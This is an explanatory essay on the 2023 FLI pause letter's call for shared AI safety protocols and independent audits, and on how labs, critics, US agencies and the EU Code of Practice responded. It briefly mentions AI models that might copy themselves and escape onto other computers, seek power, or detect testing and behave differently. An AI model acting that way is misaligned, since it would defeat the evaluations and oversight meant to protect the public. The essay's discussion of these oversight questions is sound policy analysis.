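# The 2023 pause letter's proposal for shared AI safety protocols and independent audits

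## What the letter asked for

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) is an open letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The Future of Life Institute (FLI) is a non-profit, founded in 2014, that works on large-scale risks from new technologies. GPT-4 is a large language model, a system trained on huge quantities of text that can answer questions and write prose and computer code. OpenAI released it on 14 March 2023 (Guzman, 2023, *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4*), and the letter is dated 22 March. FLI also wrote, more briefly, that the labs should use the pause to agree on common safety rules and open them to outside audit.

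Staff at the Future of Life Institute (FLI) wrote the text in consultation with experts, including the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and the heads of several AI-focused NGOs. The remaining signatories first saw it when FLI asked them to sign, according to FLI's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause on Giant AI* (2023). They included Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and at least three researchers at DeepMind, Google's AI lab. The letter had more than 1,100 signatures on 29 March, according to Kahn's *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023). FLI counted 27,565 on 5 May and 31,810 by August 2026. The early totals may be unreliable, because Akhil's FLI newsletter *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (2023) already put the figure above 30,000 on 31 March, and FLI admitted that people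 had maliciously added false names before the launch.

### The passage on protocols

FLI asked AI labs and independent experts to use the pause to jointly write and implement shared safety protocols for the design and development of advanced AI. These protocols were to be "rigorously audited and overseen by independent outside experts", and any system that followed them should be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

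Several terms here are easy to confuse. Suppose a lab has a rule that nobody may release a new model until testers have tried to extract instructions for making a pathogen from it. The rule is part of the lab's safety protocol, the set of procedures it follows to keep risks acceptable. The testers carry out an evaluation, which is a test of what the model can do or how it behaves. If a recognised body agreed on the wording of the rule so that every lab could be judged by it in the same way, the rule would be a standard. An audit is wider than an evaluation. Somebody from outside the company examines whether its claims, systems and practices meet stated criteria. The auditor might read the test records, find out who can overrule the testers and repeat some of their work. Certification is a formal statement by an accredited body that the system or the company meets the standard.

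GPT-4 had gone through an outside evaluation. OpenAI gave the Alignment Research Center early access so that its team could assess "risks from power-seeking behavior", according to the system card, the company's own account of the model's risks. *GPT-4*, a post on the forum LessWrong, quotes the passage. The stated purpose was to test the model, not to judge OpenAI's procedures against any criteria.

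FLI wanted the labs to co-write the protocols. This makes sense because they know most about how to build these systems, but it also gives them influence over the rules by which others will judge them. The independent experts are there to balance that influence. It is unclear whether the people who help write the protocols may also audit them, which would mean reviewing their own work. The word "outside" suggests a separate group of auditors.

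The letter called for shared protocols because the labs compete with each other. FLI suggested in its FAQ that the labs would like a pause but might feel competitive pressure to keep training larger models. A lab risks falling behind if it alone adopts an expensive precaution, but not if every lab has to adopt it.

The protocols would cover "design and development", the stages before a model reaches the public. The proposal doesn't mention release or use. Read strictly, it has outside experts audit the protocols themselves, which they could do by assessing the written rules without visiting a lab. But the second sentence refers to systems "adhering" to the protocols, and somebody has to establish that they do, so FLI presumably wanted an audit of the labs' conduct as well.

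FLI did not say who would appoint or pay the auditors, and an auditor whom the lab chooses and pays has a reason to keep the client happy. Nor did it specify how much access auditors would have. Someone who can only type questions into a finished model learns far less than someone who can inspect its internal workings, its training data and the company's own test results. The letter also leaves open whether a lab that fails an audit must halt the project, fix the fault or merely publish the finding, and who could force it to. Kahn noted at the time that the outside experts were unnamed and that FLI had not explained how anyone would verify the pause. These details determine whether an audit can stop a project, though a two-page letter could not be expected to settle them all.

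The letter asked the labs to both develop and implement the protocols during the pause. FLI's FAQ, dated 31 March, was more modest. Its "central hope" was that the racing companies would stop and coordinate on how to proceed more safely, and FLI conceded that the wider governance measures would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months". In the newsletter of the same day, Akhil described the pause as time to "create capacity to audit" and to design safety standards, which falls short of completing an audit. FLI's precedent was the 1975 Asilomar conference on recombinant DNA, where scientists who had halted certain experiments drew up rules for resuming the work safely.

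Two weeks later, the Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a brief for governments, described the institute's request differently. It said the labs were to pause until they had protocols in place that made their systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt. The letter's phrase "at least 6 months" fits either a pause that lasts until the protocols are in place, which could be indefinite, or one that could end after six months with no protocols written.

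### "Beyond a reasonable doubt" and footnote 4

The phrase "beyond a reasonable doubt" comes from criminal law, where it is the standard of proof a jury must apply before it convicts. Applied to AI, it requires very strong evidence from anyone who claims that a system is safe. FLI did not define "safe", which could mean no harm at all, no catastrophe, or harm below some agreed level. Critics would object that no audit could meet such a standard.

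In the letter's fourth footnote, attached to the phrase, FLI asserts that "ample legal precedent exists". Its only example is the AI principles of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, under which AI systems should function appropriately and not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The principles come from the OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). OECD recommendations are not legally binding, so "legal precedent" is a generous description. Governments that adhere to them make a political commitment to do their best.

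The larger difficulty is that the OECD principle limits the amount of risk, while FLI's test limits the amount of doubt. Write *r* for the risk that a system really poses and *t* for the most risk that society will tolerate. The OECD principle amounts to *r* ≤ *t*, with *t* above zero, because some risks are reasonable ones. FLI's test is closer to

P(*r* ≤ *t* | evidence) ≥ 1 − ε,

where ε is the small amount of doubt that a reasonable person would ignore, and *t* has no stated value and might even be zero. Consider a new model of car that nobody has crash-tested. It may well be as safe as the cars already on the road, in which case *r* ≤ *t* holds. It still fails the second test, because nobody yet has the evidence.

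In the OECD's *Robustness, security and safety (Principle 1.4)*, the idea of an unreasonable risk comes from existing law, such as consumer protection, and governments must determine how far that law applies to AI. The commentary also recognises that protection has costs and that some risks call for stricter prevention than others. The letter's standard of "beyond a reasonable doubt" has no obvious place in this weighing of costs against harms.

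In FLI's defence, the two tests differ less as the possible harm grows. If the worst outcome is the "loss of control of our civilization", which the letter raises as a danger, then even a modest doubt about safety is an unreasonable risk. FLI came close to this argument when it wrote in the body of the letter that confidence in a system must increase with the size of its potential effects. In the same paragraph, though, it asked only that the risks be "manageable", and so accepted that some would remain. The footnote does not reconcile the two tests, and they still differ widely for everyday harms such as a chatbot's bad advice.

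### The OpenAI remark

FLI had a more useful source for the idea of outside review in a statement from an AI lab, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond*. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI systems generally smarter than humans. It wrote that at some point "it may be important to get independent review" before a lab begins training a new model, and suggested that the most advanced projects might agree to limit how fast they increase their computing power. FLI quoted this passage and replied, "We agree. That point is now."

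The sentence just before the one FLI quoted is firmer. In it, OpenAI said it thought it important that efforts like its own "submit to independent audits before releasing new systems", and promised more detail later that year. OpenAI also favoured public standards for when to halt a training run, release a model or withdraw one. It had therefore already accepted outside audits before release in principle, but FLI wanted review to start immediately and to take place before training.

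This reflects a disagreement about how people learn whether a system is safe. OpenAI argued in the same statement for releasing successively more powerful systems and learning from their use, in "a tight feedback loop", which makes release part of how people find the dangers. FLI holds that people must find the dangers before release, because the next system might do serious damage before anyone has learned from it.

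### From a request to a legal duty

The letter also mentions auditing a second time. FLI wrote that AI developers must work with policymakers to speed up the creation of "robust AI governance systems", and listed "a robust auditing and certification ecosystem" as one of seven items. Labs and experts were to develop the protocols during the pause, while developers and governments were to work on this ecosystem "in parallel", with no deadline. It would require a whole profession of auditors, along with bodies to accredit them and meaningful certificates. The letter does not apply the test of reasonable doubt to this ecosystem.

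*Policymaking in the Pause*, dated 12 April 2023, develops this second request. The first of its seven recommendations is that governments mandate third-party auditing and certification, whether or not the labs heed the letter. Various kinds of audit requirements have since become law, but at the time FLI pointed out that the United States did not require a third-party risk assessment before a company deployed a powerful AI system at scale.

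The duty would apply to models that are general-purpose, trained with large amounts of computing power, or intended for settings likely to affect people's rights or wellbeing. This class is much wider than systems "more powerful than GPT-4" and could include a credit-scoring program, one of the brief's examples of a risky system. Accredited outside auditors would test such systems for dangers including use as weapons and unethical behaviour, and no developer could deploy one without a certificate. To get a certificate, the developer would have to show that it had taken appropriate measures against the risks, disclose any "residual risks deemed tolerable", and have established procedures for limiting the harm from them.

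FLI modeled its proposal on the conformity assessment in the European Union's AI Act, which was then still a draft. The draft required high-risk systems to be assessed against set standards before deployment and again after any substantial modification. It required an independent third party to carry out the assessment only in some cases, so FLI was asking for more than the draft required.

Tolerable residual risk is a weaker standard than the letter's wording, and probably a necessary one, since a certifier who had to exclude every reasonable doubt might never certify anything. It is hard to square with another part of the brief, where FLI criticised the voluntary American framework for letting organisations simply "accept" the risks they create for society. FLI would presumably answer that under its scheme an outsider checks the judgement, though it does not say in the brief who decides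 what is tolerable. FLI also moved the certification requirement to deployment. For the training stage, it separately proposed that governments make access to large amounts of computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. It acknowledged that six months might not be enough to achieve all of this.

### Later restatements

No lab paused. When the six months ran out, the Future of Life Institute called for a rigorous auditing process and for deployment licences that depended on developers proving their systems "safe, secure, and ethical" (*As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation on Advanced AI*, 2023).

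A fuller scheme followed in October, and it fills several of the letter's gaps. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Governance Scorecard and Safety Standards Policy* (2023) sorts AI systems into four levels of danger, adapted from a scale used by the AI company Anthropic, with requirements that rise at each step:

- Systems with negligible potential for harm, such as a program that only plays chess, face no requirements.
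- For systems with early signs of dangerous capabilities, the developer registers before training. National authorities then audit the model, both with and without access to its internals.
- For systems that could do major harm, or that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train, a national authority approves a safety plan before training. Before deployment it must also approve the lab's calculation that the risk of major harm lies below an authorised level.
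- For systems that might lead to AGI, or that took more than 10²⁷ operations, an international agency must certify a formal proof that the model meets its specifications, alignment with human values among them.

The auditors here are public authorities. The lab must prove its case to government-appointed experts, much as a drug company does to the US Food and Drug Administration, and it cannot deploy a system without approval. Who pays is still unstated. Two tests also replace the 2023 letter's single test of safety beyond a reasonable doubt. The third level requires a numerical bound on risk, which openly allows some risk, and the fourth requires a proof, which is a stricter standard than reasonable doubt.

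By the letter's first anniversary, FLI had largely given up on appealing to the labs. In *The Pause Letter* (2024), Anthony Aguirre, FLI's executive director, repeated the demand for shared protocols audited by independent outside experts, but he addressed it to lawmakers and wrote that safety "will have to be imposed from the outside".

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) launched its *Statement on Superintelligence* on 22 October 2025, as Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported. The statement replaces the demand for a pause with a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks. The prohibition would stand until there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". By June 2026 FLI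 counted 134,015 signatures. Unlike the 2023 pause, which had a minimum length, the prohibition has no date attached, only conditions for ending it. The statement includes no protocols or auditors. Scientific consensus takes the place of the audit, but nobody is named to judge when it exists. The statement also requires public consent, which the 2023 letter's passage on protocols did not.

Stuart Russell, whom FLI had consulted on the original letter, said this was not a ban or moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. His comment appears in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition on Superintelligence*. On that reading, the proposal keeps the 2023 letter's aim but not its means of checking whether anyone has met it. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), which FLI lists among its open letters,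 restored some of those checks in March 2026. It repeats the prohibition and adds a call for "pre-development review and independent oversight" of highly autonomous systems that people may not be able to control.

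## How companies, critics and standards bodies responded

Much of the argument in the spring of 2023 was about whether anyone could enforce the pause and whether Chinese labs would use it to catch up. People split differently over the protocols and audits. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, did not pause, but he asked the US Senate for independent audits within two months of the letter. Some people who wanted a pause refused to sign because they thought no audit could do what FLI asked.

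### What the supporters wanted

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, Bengio admitted there was little hope that companies would slow down. He argued that oversight was needed because competition had given less cautious companies the advantage since the release of ChatGPT, and he suspected that many people inside the labs wanted regulation that would bind everyone equally. He noted that society already accepts some delay in return for safety with chemicals, aircraft, drugs and cars.

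Stuart Russell told the World Economic Forum in a 2023 interview that the pause would let regulation catch up. He was stricter than FLI had been about what should follow a failed check. He said a developer that cannot make its system obey the rules may not release it, and that "it's very difficult" is no more an excuse for the developer than for the operator of a nuclear plant that explodes. But when the interviewer asked what he was advising policymakers to do, Russell said he was not yet ready to write down the rules. The clearest one he offered was a ban on machines impersonating people, which is far from a protocol for designing advanced AI. This suggests that auditors in 2023 would have had few agreed rules to check systems against.

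The signatures are weak evidence of support for the protocols. Struckman and Kupiec (2023), in *Why They're Worried*, emailed 143 early signatories, received 37 contributions and spoke with 21 people. Almost none of them had much hope of a six-month pause when they signed, and the computer scientist Moshe Vardi "disagreed with almost every line". Most wanted to get the attention of developers, regulators or the public. All thought AI needed some regulation, and a few described something close to an audit. Alessandro Perilli, a former technology executive, wanted somebody to be able to examine the training data and methods behind newly deployed models, though he did not want OpenAI to stop its work. James Koppel thought that nothing more powerful than GPT-4 was safe to develop, so on his view an auditor could not approve any such model. About three-quarters of the people contacted did not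 contribute, so signatories in general may have held a different mix of views.

*Towards best practices in AGI safety and governance* (Schuett, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey about what companies trying to build AGI should do. Of the 92 experts invited from AI labs, universities and civil society, 51 replied. They rated 50 practices from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). Third-party audits of models had a mean score of 1.8, with 98% of respondents agreeing somewhat or strongly. Third-party audits of governance, meaning how a company makes and enforces its safety decisions, scored 1.3. Checking whether a lab follows its protocols is closer to a governance audit than to a test of one model, so the 98% probably overstates support for what FLI had proposed.

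Schuett and colleagues chose the experts themselves, and about half of the respondents worked at AGI labs. The researchers also suspected that the abstract wording of the statements raised agreement. Someone can favour audits in general but reject every concrete proposal about who picks the auditor. Lab employees gave only lukewarm support to notifying a government before deploying a powerful system (a mean score of 0.5, compared with 1.5 among academics), although the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant.

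### OpenAI's answer

At an MIT event in April 2023, Altman said he agreed with parts of the letter's thrust but that it lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Business Today's *Sam Altman reacts to Elon Musk and other tech experts' letter* (2023). The following month he signed a 22-word statement on the risk of extinction from AI. Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023) remarked that this statement was hardly more nuanced.

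His complaint still had some substance, because nobody can apply a rule to systems "more powerful than GPT-4" without a measure of power. In its FAQ, the Future of Life Institute replied to this kind of criticism that the total computation used in training is a good proxy, and that a pause could apply above some threshold. Altman came close to accepting this in May, when he told senators that a computation threshold would be the easiest way to decide which models need a licence, though he preferred thresholds based on what a model can do.

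He said so on 16 May 2023, before a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee. Senator John Kennedy asked each witness for two or three reforms, and the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, contains Altman's list:

- a new agency that would license every project above a set level of capability, with the power to revoke a licence;
- safety standards, with specific tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as whether it can copy itself and escape onto other computers;
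- independent audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency, who would say whether the model complies with the stated thresholds.

Altman's scheme fills two gaps in FLI's. The agency could withdraw a licence after a failed audit, and auditors would have a written threshold to check a model against. In other respects Altman asked for less. He proposed testing models before deployment, whereas FLI wanted protocols that covered design and development. He also told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licensing scheme was meant for the approach to AGI, not for what models could do at the time, whereas FLI thought the time had already come. Russell said in his interview that Altman was "essentially agreeing with the open letter", which is true of enforceable safety criteria but not of the timing.

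The two other witnesses disagreed about what an outsider should examine. Christina Montgomery of IBM wanted rules for particular uses of AI, such as in elections, and thought existing regulators could enforce them sooner than a new agency could. One merit of her approach is that it recognizes how heavily the harm from a model depends on what people do with it. Hirono replied that the same tool can write a joke or help with election fraud, so a regulator who looks only at declared uses may miss the dangerous ones. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the one the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) conducts for medicines.

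Kennedy also asked whether anyone would be qualified to administer such rules, and Altman offered to send recommendations. The offer was natural in 2023, when most of the expertise was in the labs, but it shows how easily the industry could end up choosing its own overseers.

OpenAI's written positions were softer than Altman's three points. In *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, Altman (2023) wrote that independent experts should validate the company's safety approaches and that outside assessments should inform its decisions "at least in part", which would give the assessors no veto. In comments to a US government consultation, OpenAI said that voluntary commitments should suffice on some issues, including testing before deployment. Voluntary testing is compatible with licensing if the first applies to present models and the second to much stronger ones. A less charitable reading is that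 the company welcomed binding rules mainly when they were some way off. By May 2025, Altman's emphasis had changed. He warned the Senate Commerce Committee that requiring government approval before companies release AI models would be disastrous for American leadership in the field.

### Critics who wanted oversight of present systems

FLI's letter cited "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the risks of large language models. Its listed authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied within days. According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with a number of FLI's recommendations, such as watermarks that help people tell synthetic media from real, but thought that "fearmongering and AI hype" overshadowed these recommendations. They argued that the harms are already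 here and come from the people and corporations that deploy automated systems. In *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, published by DAIR, the research institute that Gebru founded, they asked regulators to focus on transparency, accountability and preventing exploitative labour practices.

This objection has practical consequences for audits. An auditor of the labs' protocols for advanced AI would probably never look at a program that ranks job applicants and marks down women, because it is far less powerful than GPT-4. Skilled auditors are also scarce, and working on systems that nobody has built yet would leave them less time for systems that are hurting people. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quoted Mitchell as saying that "ignoring active harms right now" was a privilege some people do not have.

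FLI answered in its FAQ that it was also concerned about discrimination, misinformation and the concentration of economic power, and that the challenges were "not mutually exclusive". Its April 2023 policy brief extended the proposal for mandatory audits to systems such as credit scoring. Bengio thought people should weigh every risk by its size and probability, and called the harm to people alive today much more tangible. Many of the signatories Struckman and Kupiec interviewed had similar concerns, including job losses, misinformation and the treatment of content moderators in poor countries.

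The two camps could share much of the auditing process. Checking a model for racial bias and checking whether it can help with weapons both require access to the training data and the company's own test results. The camps would still have to decide which systems to check first. On that question, the Stochastic Parrots response was closer to FLI's position than to Altman's, because his licensing scheme would have exempted existing models.

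### Whether any audit could meet the test

Other critics shared FLI's fears but doubted its remedy. One reader of the letter, who thought a six-month pause would be good, declined to sign because they knew of no audit or protocol that could prove future AI systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". The reader feared that if the letter succeeded, the labs could agree on some protocols and announce that these met the test. A signatory who then objected would have to explain why they had endorsed the idea. Another reader replied that the pause had no fixed end, so a signatory need only believe that the labs should wait until such protocols exist.

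Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for many years that advanced AI could kill everyone, thought a six-month pause was far too short. *Mati's introduction to pausing giant AI experiments* lists the letter alongside his essay for *TIME* magazine, "Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough. We Need to Shut it All Down". If Yudkowsky is right, protocols written in six months would do harm, because they would give the labs a reason to resume.

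The test is demanding. Suppose that testers run 3,000 independent trials, each an attempt to make a model do something dangerous, and the model never fails. If its true failure rate is *p*, the probability of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. The testers can therefore exclude, at 95% confidence, only failure rates above about 0.1%. If users made a million such attempts a day, a model that failed at that rate would fail about a thousand times daily. To exclude failure rates above one in a million, the testers would need about three million trials without a failure.

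Raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of trials needed only from 3,000 to about 4,600, but dividing the tolerated failure rate by a thousand multiplies that number by a thousand. Testers could therefore establish safety "beyond a reasonable doubt" if society tolerated a fairly high rate of failure, as it may for bad advice from a chatbot, but not when a single failure could be catastrophic.

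The second limit is that the result holds only for conditions like those tested, and more trials do not help with this. Users may find an attack that no tester tried. A company may connect the model to new tools, or the model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently elsewhere. In any of these cases, even three million clean trials could be poor evidence.

Testing what a model can do partly gets around this. If skilled testers cannot get useful instructions for making a pathogen out of it by any method, how it tends to behave hardly matters. Such a test gives no reassurance once the model has the ability, which is the case FLI was most worried about.

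Most defenders of audits would rather give up the idea that an audit can prove a system safe. An accountant who audits a company certifies that its accounts are fair, not that it will still exist in ten years. Someone auditing an AI developer can similarly check whether its test results support its claims. Marcus proposed a similar review to the senators, in which the developer would make a safety case, an argument with evidence that the benefits outweigh the harms, and qualified outside reviewers would judge whether it had addressed enough. Such audits are feasible and useful, but a developer could pass one honestly and still release a dangerous system if neither it nor the auditor had thought of the danger.

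### Cost and timing

Trade associations were more concerned with what audits would cost and who could carry them out. They raised these concerns with the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which in 2023 asked the public how to hold AI companies accountable. The consultation was about AI in general, not FLI's proposal. TechNet, which represents technology companies, said it was too early to require independent audits. The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, wanted companies to assess themselves. HRPA, a human-resources association, argued that there were no mature and accepted standards for judging whether a hiring system is fair, and that compulsory audits could deepen mistrust and violate intellectual property rights. The US Chamber of Commerce put the cost of an audit at "hundreds of thousands of dollars".

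The point about standards is a good one, because without agreed criteria two competent auditors can reach opposite verdicts on the same system, and a certificate means little. The point about cost is a stronger argument for exempting small developers than for exempting the labs that FLI had in mind. A $500,000 audit adds 0.5% to the budget of a lab that spends $100 million on training a model, but 25% to the budget of a start-up with $2 million.

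The Certification Working Group, by contrast, told NTIA that the costs of audits were modest compared with those of developing the systems. NTIA listed ways to reduce audit costs, such as letting auditors run specific queries on a company's data without obtaining all of it. Another commenter, Farley, argued that market incentives probably favour lax audits, if they have any effect at all. The Centre for the Governance of AI, where Schuett and colleagues work, wanted the law to require developers of foundation models to have their models and governance audited by third parties before and after deployment. Foundation models are the large general-purpose models on which other products run.

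NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance*, published in March 2024, a year after the letter, recommended that federal agencies require independent evaluations and inspections of high-risk AI "as needed". NTIA conceded that auditing all high-risk systems might not yet be feasible, because there were too few trained people, methods and institutions, and that some requirements might have to be delayed. But it also expected "forcing functions" to make the field mature faster. A legal duty to undergo audits gives auditors customers and gives everyone a reason to finish the standards. This is a fair answer to the objection that audits are premature, as long as the law sets a starting date. Without one, companies can put off audits because there are too few auditors, which leaves auditors without the business they need to expand.

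NTIA said that audits should, at a minimum, be able to evaluate claims about a system's fitness for its purpose, its performance, and the processes and controls around it, which is much less than proof of safety. It also said that while standards were lacking, auditors should disclose their methods and their criteria for independence so that others could check their work.

### The standards bodies' offer

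Three international standards bodies answered the letter directly: the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) and the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications. Digital Watch's *IEC, ISO, and ITU respond to open letter asking for a pause* reported their view that international standards could underpin regulation and provide "appropriate guardrails" for AI development. The three bodies also invited interested parties to join their work and encourage the adoption of its results.

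International standards would fit FLI's proposal for shared protocols and supply the criteria that HRPA found missing. Alan Winfield, who signed the letter, told Struckman and Kupiec that regulation promotes innovation because it brings standards and "an agreed way of doing things". He gave as examples the internet and the plugs that let people use a laptop anywhere in the world.

Standards take time to agree on, and companies can ignore them unless a law or a customer requires compliance. Schuett and colleagues described a simple model of how practices usually become law: companies try out different practices, the best ones become known, standards bodies write them down, and legislators turn them into law. These steps can overlap, but FLI wanted the labs to get from the first to something like the third in six months. In May 2023 Schuett and colleagues could find no public effort to write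 standards specifically for AGI labs. ISO and the IEC had a standard on AI risk management, ISO/IEC 23894, which others were still adapting for developers of general-purpose systems.

The experts on AI safety also seem to have known little about risk management standards. Schuett and colleagues asked them whether labs should adopt an enterprise risk management framework, and gave an ISO standard as one of two examples. A quarter answered "I don't know", the highest share for any of the 50 practices in the survey.

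## What became of the shared safety protocols

The labs wrote no joint protocol in the six months FLI had proposed. Over the next three years they made promises to governments, and the largest American labs each wrote their own rules for managing dangerous models. The European Union then published a common procedure, the closest anyone has come to the shared protocols in the letter.

### From joint promises to separate rules

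The White House obtained the first voluntary commitments in July 2023, from seven companies that included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Nine more companies had joined by July 2024, but Elon Musk's xAI had not, nor had any Chinese developer. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes the eight commitments. They included letting people inside and outside the company attack its models to find dangerous behaviour (red-teaming), and protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. The White House set no penalty for breaking the commitments and created no way to check whether companies kept them.

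In the same month, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit industry association that Amazon and Meta joined in May 2024. As in FLI's proposal, the labs work out safety practices together. But the forum is an association of companies, whereas FLI wanted independent experts to write the rules with the labs. Its technical reports are guidance that members don't have to follow.

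At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies made the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. This time xAI signed, as did Mistral of France and Zhipu of China, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to publish a safety framework setting out how it would manage severe risks. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the model's risks below its thresholds. The commitments were voluntary and left each company to explain what part, if any, outsiders would play. Like the White House text, they do not mention FLI's letter.

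The companies at Seoul had thus agreed to set thresholds without agreeing on what they should be. This made signing much easier, since rivals did not have to settle how much risk society should tolerate. It also suited the labs that already had their own frameworks, the first of which Anthropic had published in September 2023.

The frameworks nevertheless look alike. A developer describes capability thresholds, which are abilities that would make a model seriously dangerous, such as giving a novice real help with a biological weapon. It runs evaluations to check whether a model has reached one. If so, it applies safeguards, such as stricter filters on the model's answers or stronger protection for the weights. The evaluation non-profit METR drew on these elements, and more heavily on the EU's rules, for its *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for a hypothetical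 developer.

The frameworks differ more in who checks the developer's judgement. Anthropic's includes commitments to third-party audits, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), a report card on nine AI companies. The index urges Google DeepMind to establish an independent audit, and says it is unclear which body inside the company could halt a deployment against its executives' wishes. Several American states have since made such frameworks compulsory for large developers.

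### The EU Code of Practice

The EU published its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice on 10 July 2025. Its Safety and Security chapter is for developers of the most advanced models, which the EU's AI Act classes as carrying "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, which is close to outside estimates for GPT-4's training.

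Independent experts appointed by the European Commission led the drafting for nine months, and companies, civil society and other experts commented. The companies had a smaller role than the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had proposed, since it had wanted the labs to help write the rules. The *Safety & Security Chapter* does not cite the letter, though FLI hosts the full text on its website.

The Code is voluntary, but the duties in the AI Act are not. A company that signs can show that it obeys the Act by following the Code, and one that doesn't sign must show it some other way. For each new model, a signatory has to go through roughly these steps:

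1. It writes a framework describing how it assesses and reduces risk, and gives the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy. The framework must be final at least two weeks before the model goes on the market.
2. It identifies the risks. Four are compulsory: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people.
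3. It tests the model, works out how harm could come about, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
4. It compares the results with tiers of risk that it has defined in advance, adds a safety margin, and decides whether the risk is acceptable. If not, it may not go ahead until it has added safeguards and repeated the assessment.
5. It sends the AI Office a report that justifies the decision and states the conditions under which the justification would fail.

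After release, the company must also monitor the model, update the report on its most capable models, normally every six months, and report serious incidents. It has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure and ten days to report a death.

The protocol is only partly shared, because in the fourth step each company sets its own risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be higher than any the model has reached. Suppose one lab sets its biological tier at "helps a novice make a known pathogen", and another at "helps an expert design a new one". A model that can do the first but not the second would trigger stronger safeguards at the first lab and perhaps not at the second, even if both followed the Code. Each lab must justify its tiers to the AI Office, which could make the tiers more similar over time. The Code also requires that risk be "acceptable",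 a weaker standard than the letter's "safe beyond a reasonable doubt".

#### When outsiders must test a model

A signatory must have independent external evaluators, as well as its own staff, test its model for each systemic risk. Technology's Legal Edge (2025), a legal blog, noted that there had been discussions about removing this rule before the final version made it mandatory.

The evaluators must have no financial, operational or management dependence on the company and must reach their conclusions free from its control. The company still chooses them, and the Code does not bar it from paying them. A testing firm that relies on one lab's contracts for its income would presumably not qualify, though one with many clients might.

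The Code is far more specific than the letter about the access evaluators should get. It calls for adequate time, suggesting at least 20 business days in most cases, as well as enough computing power and relevant information about training data and past tests. Where appropriate, evaluators should also get the version of the model with the fewest safeguards, because a model that refuses to answer may still contain dangerous knowledge that someone could extract by removing the safeguards later.

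The first of two exceptions covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that do not materially raise the risk, and the company must not foresee any materially different way it could cause harm. A cheaper, smaller version of an existing model would often qualify. The reference can be any model on the market before July 2025, if the company knows enough about it and has no reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable. Some of these models never went through the Code's full assessment, so the exception rests partly on the assumption that they were safe.

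The second exception applies when a company cannot find qualified evaluators despite starting its search early, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days. The company must explain the absence of outside evaluators to the AI Office and allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. The exception is sensible in a field with few evaluators, although a company in a hurry has little reason to search hard.

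After release, the company must also give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to its most capable version, unless the first exception applies. It may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and it normally cannot delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

All of this concerns tests of the model. The company itself assesses, at least once a year, whether it has kept to its framework. It brings in outside auditors only "as appropriate", so FLI's demand for outside experts to audit the protocols is only half met. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) includes a checklist for the company's internal responsibilities for this assessment, because the drafters' wording needed clarifying.

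#### Who signed, and who enforces it

The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai are not on the list. They still have to obey the AI Act if they offer general-purpose AI models in Europe.

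The AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Developers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about their obligations, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

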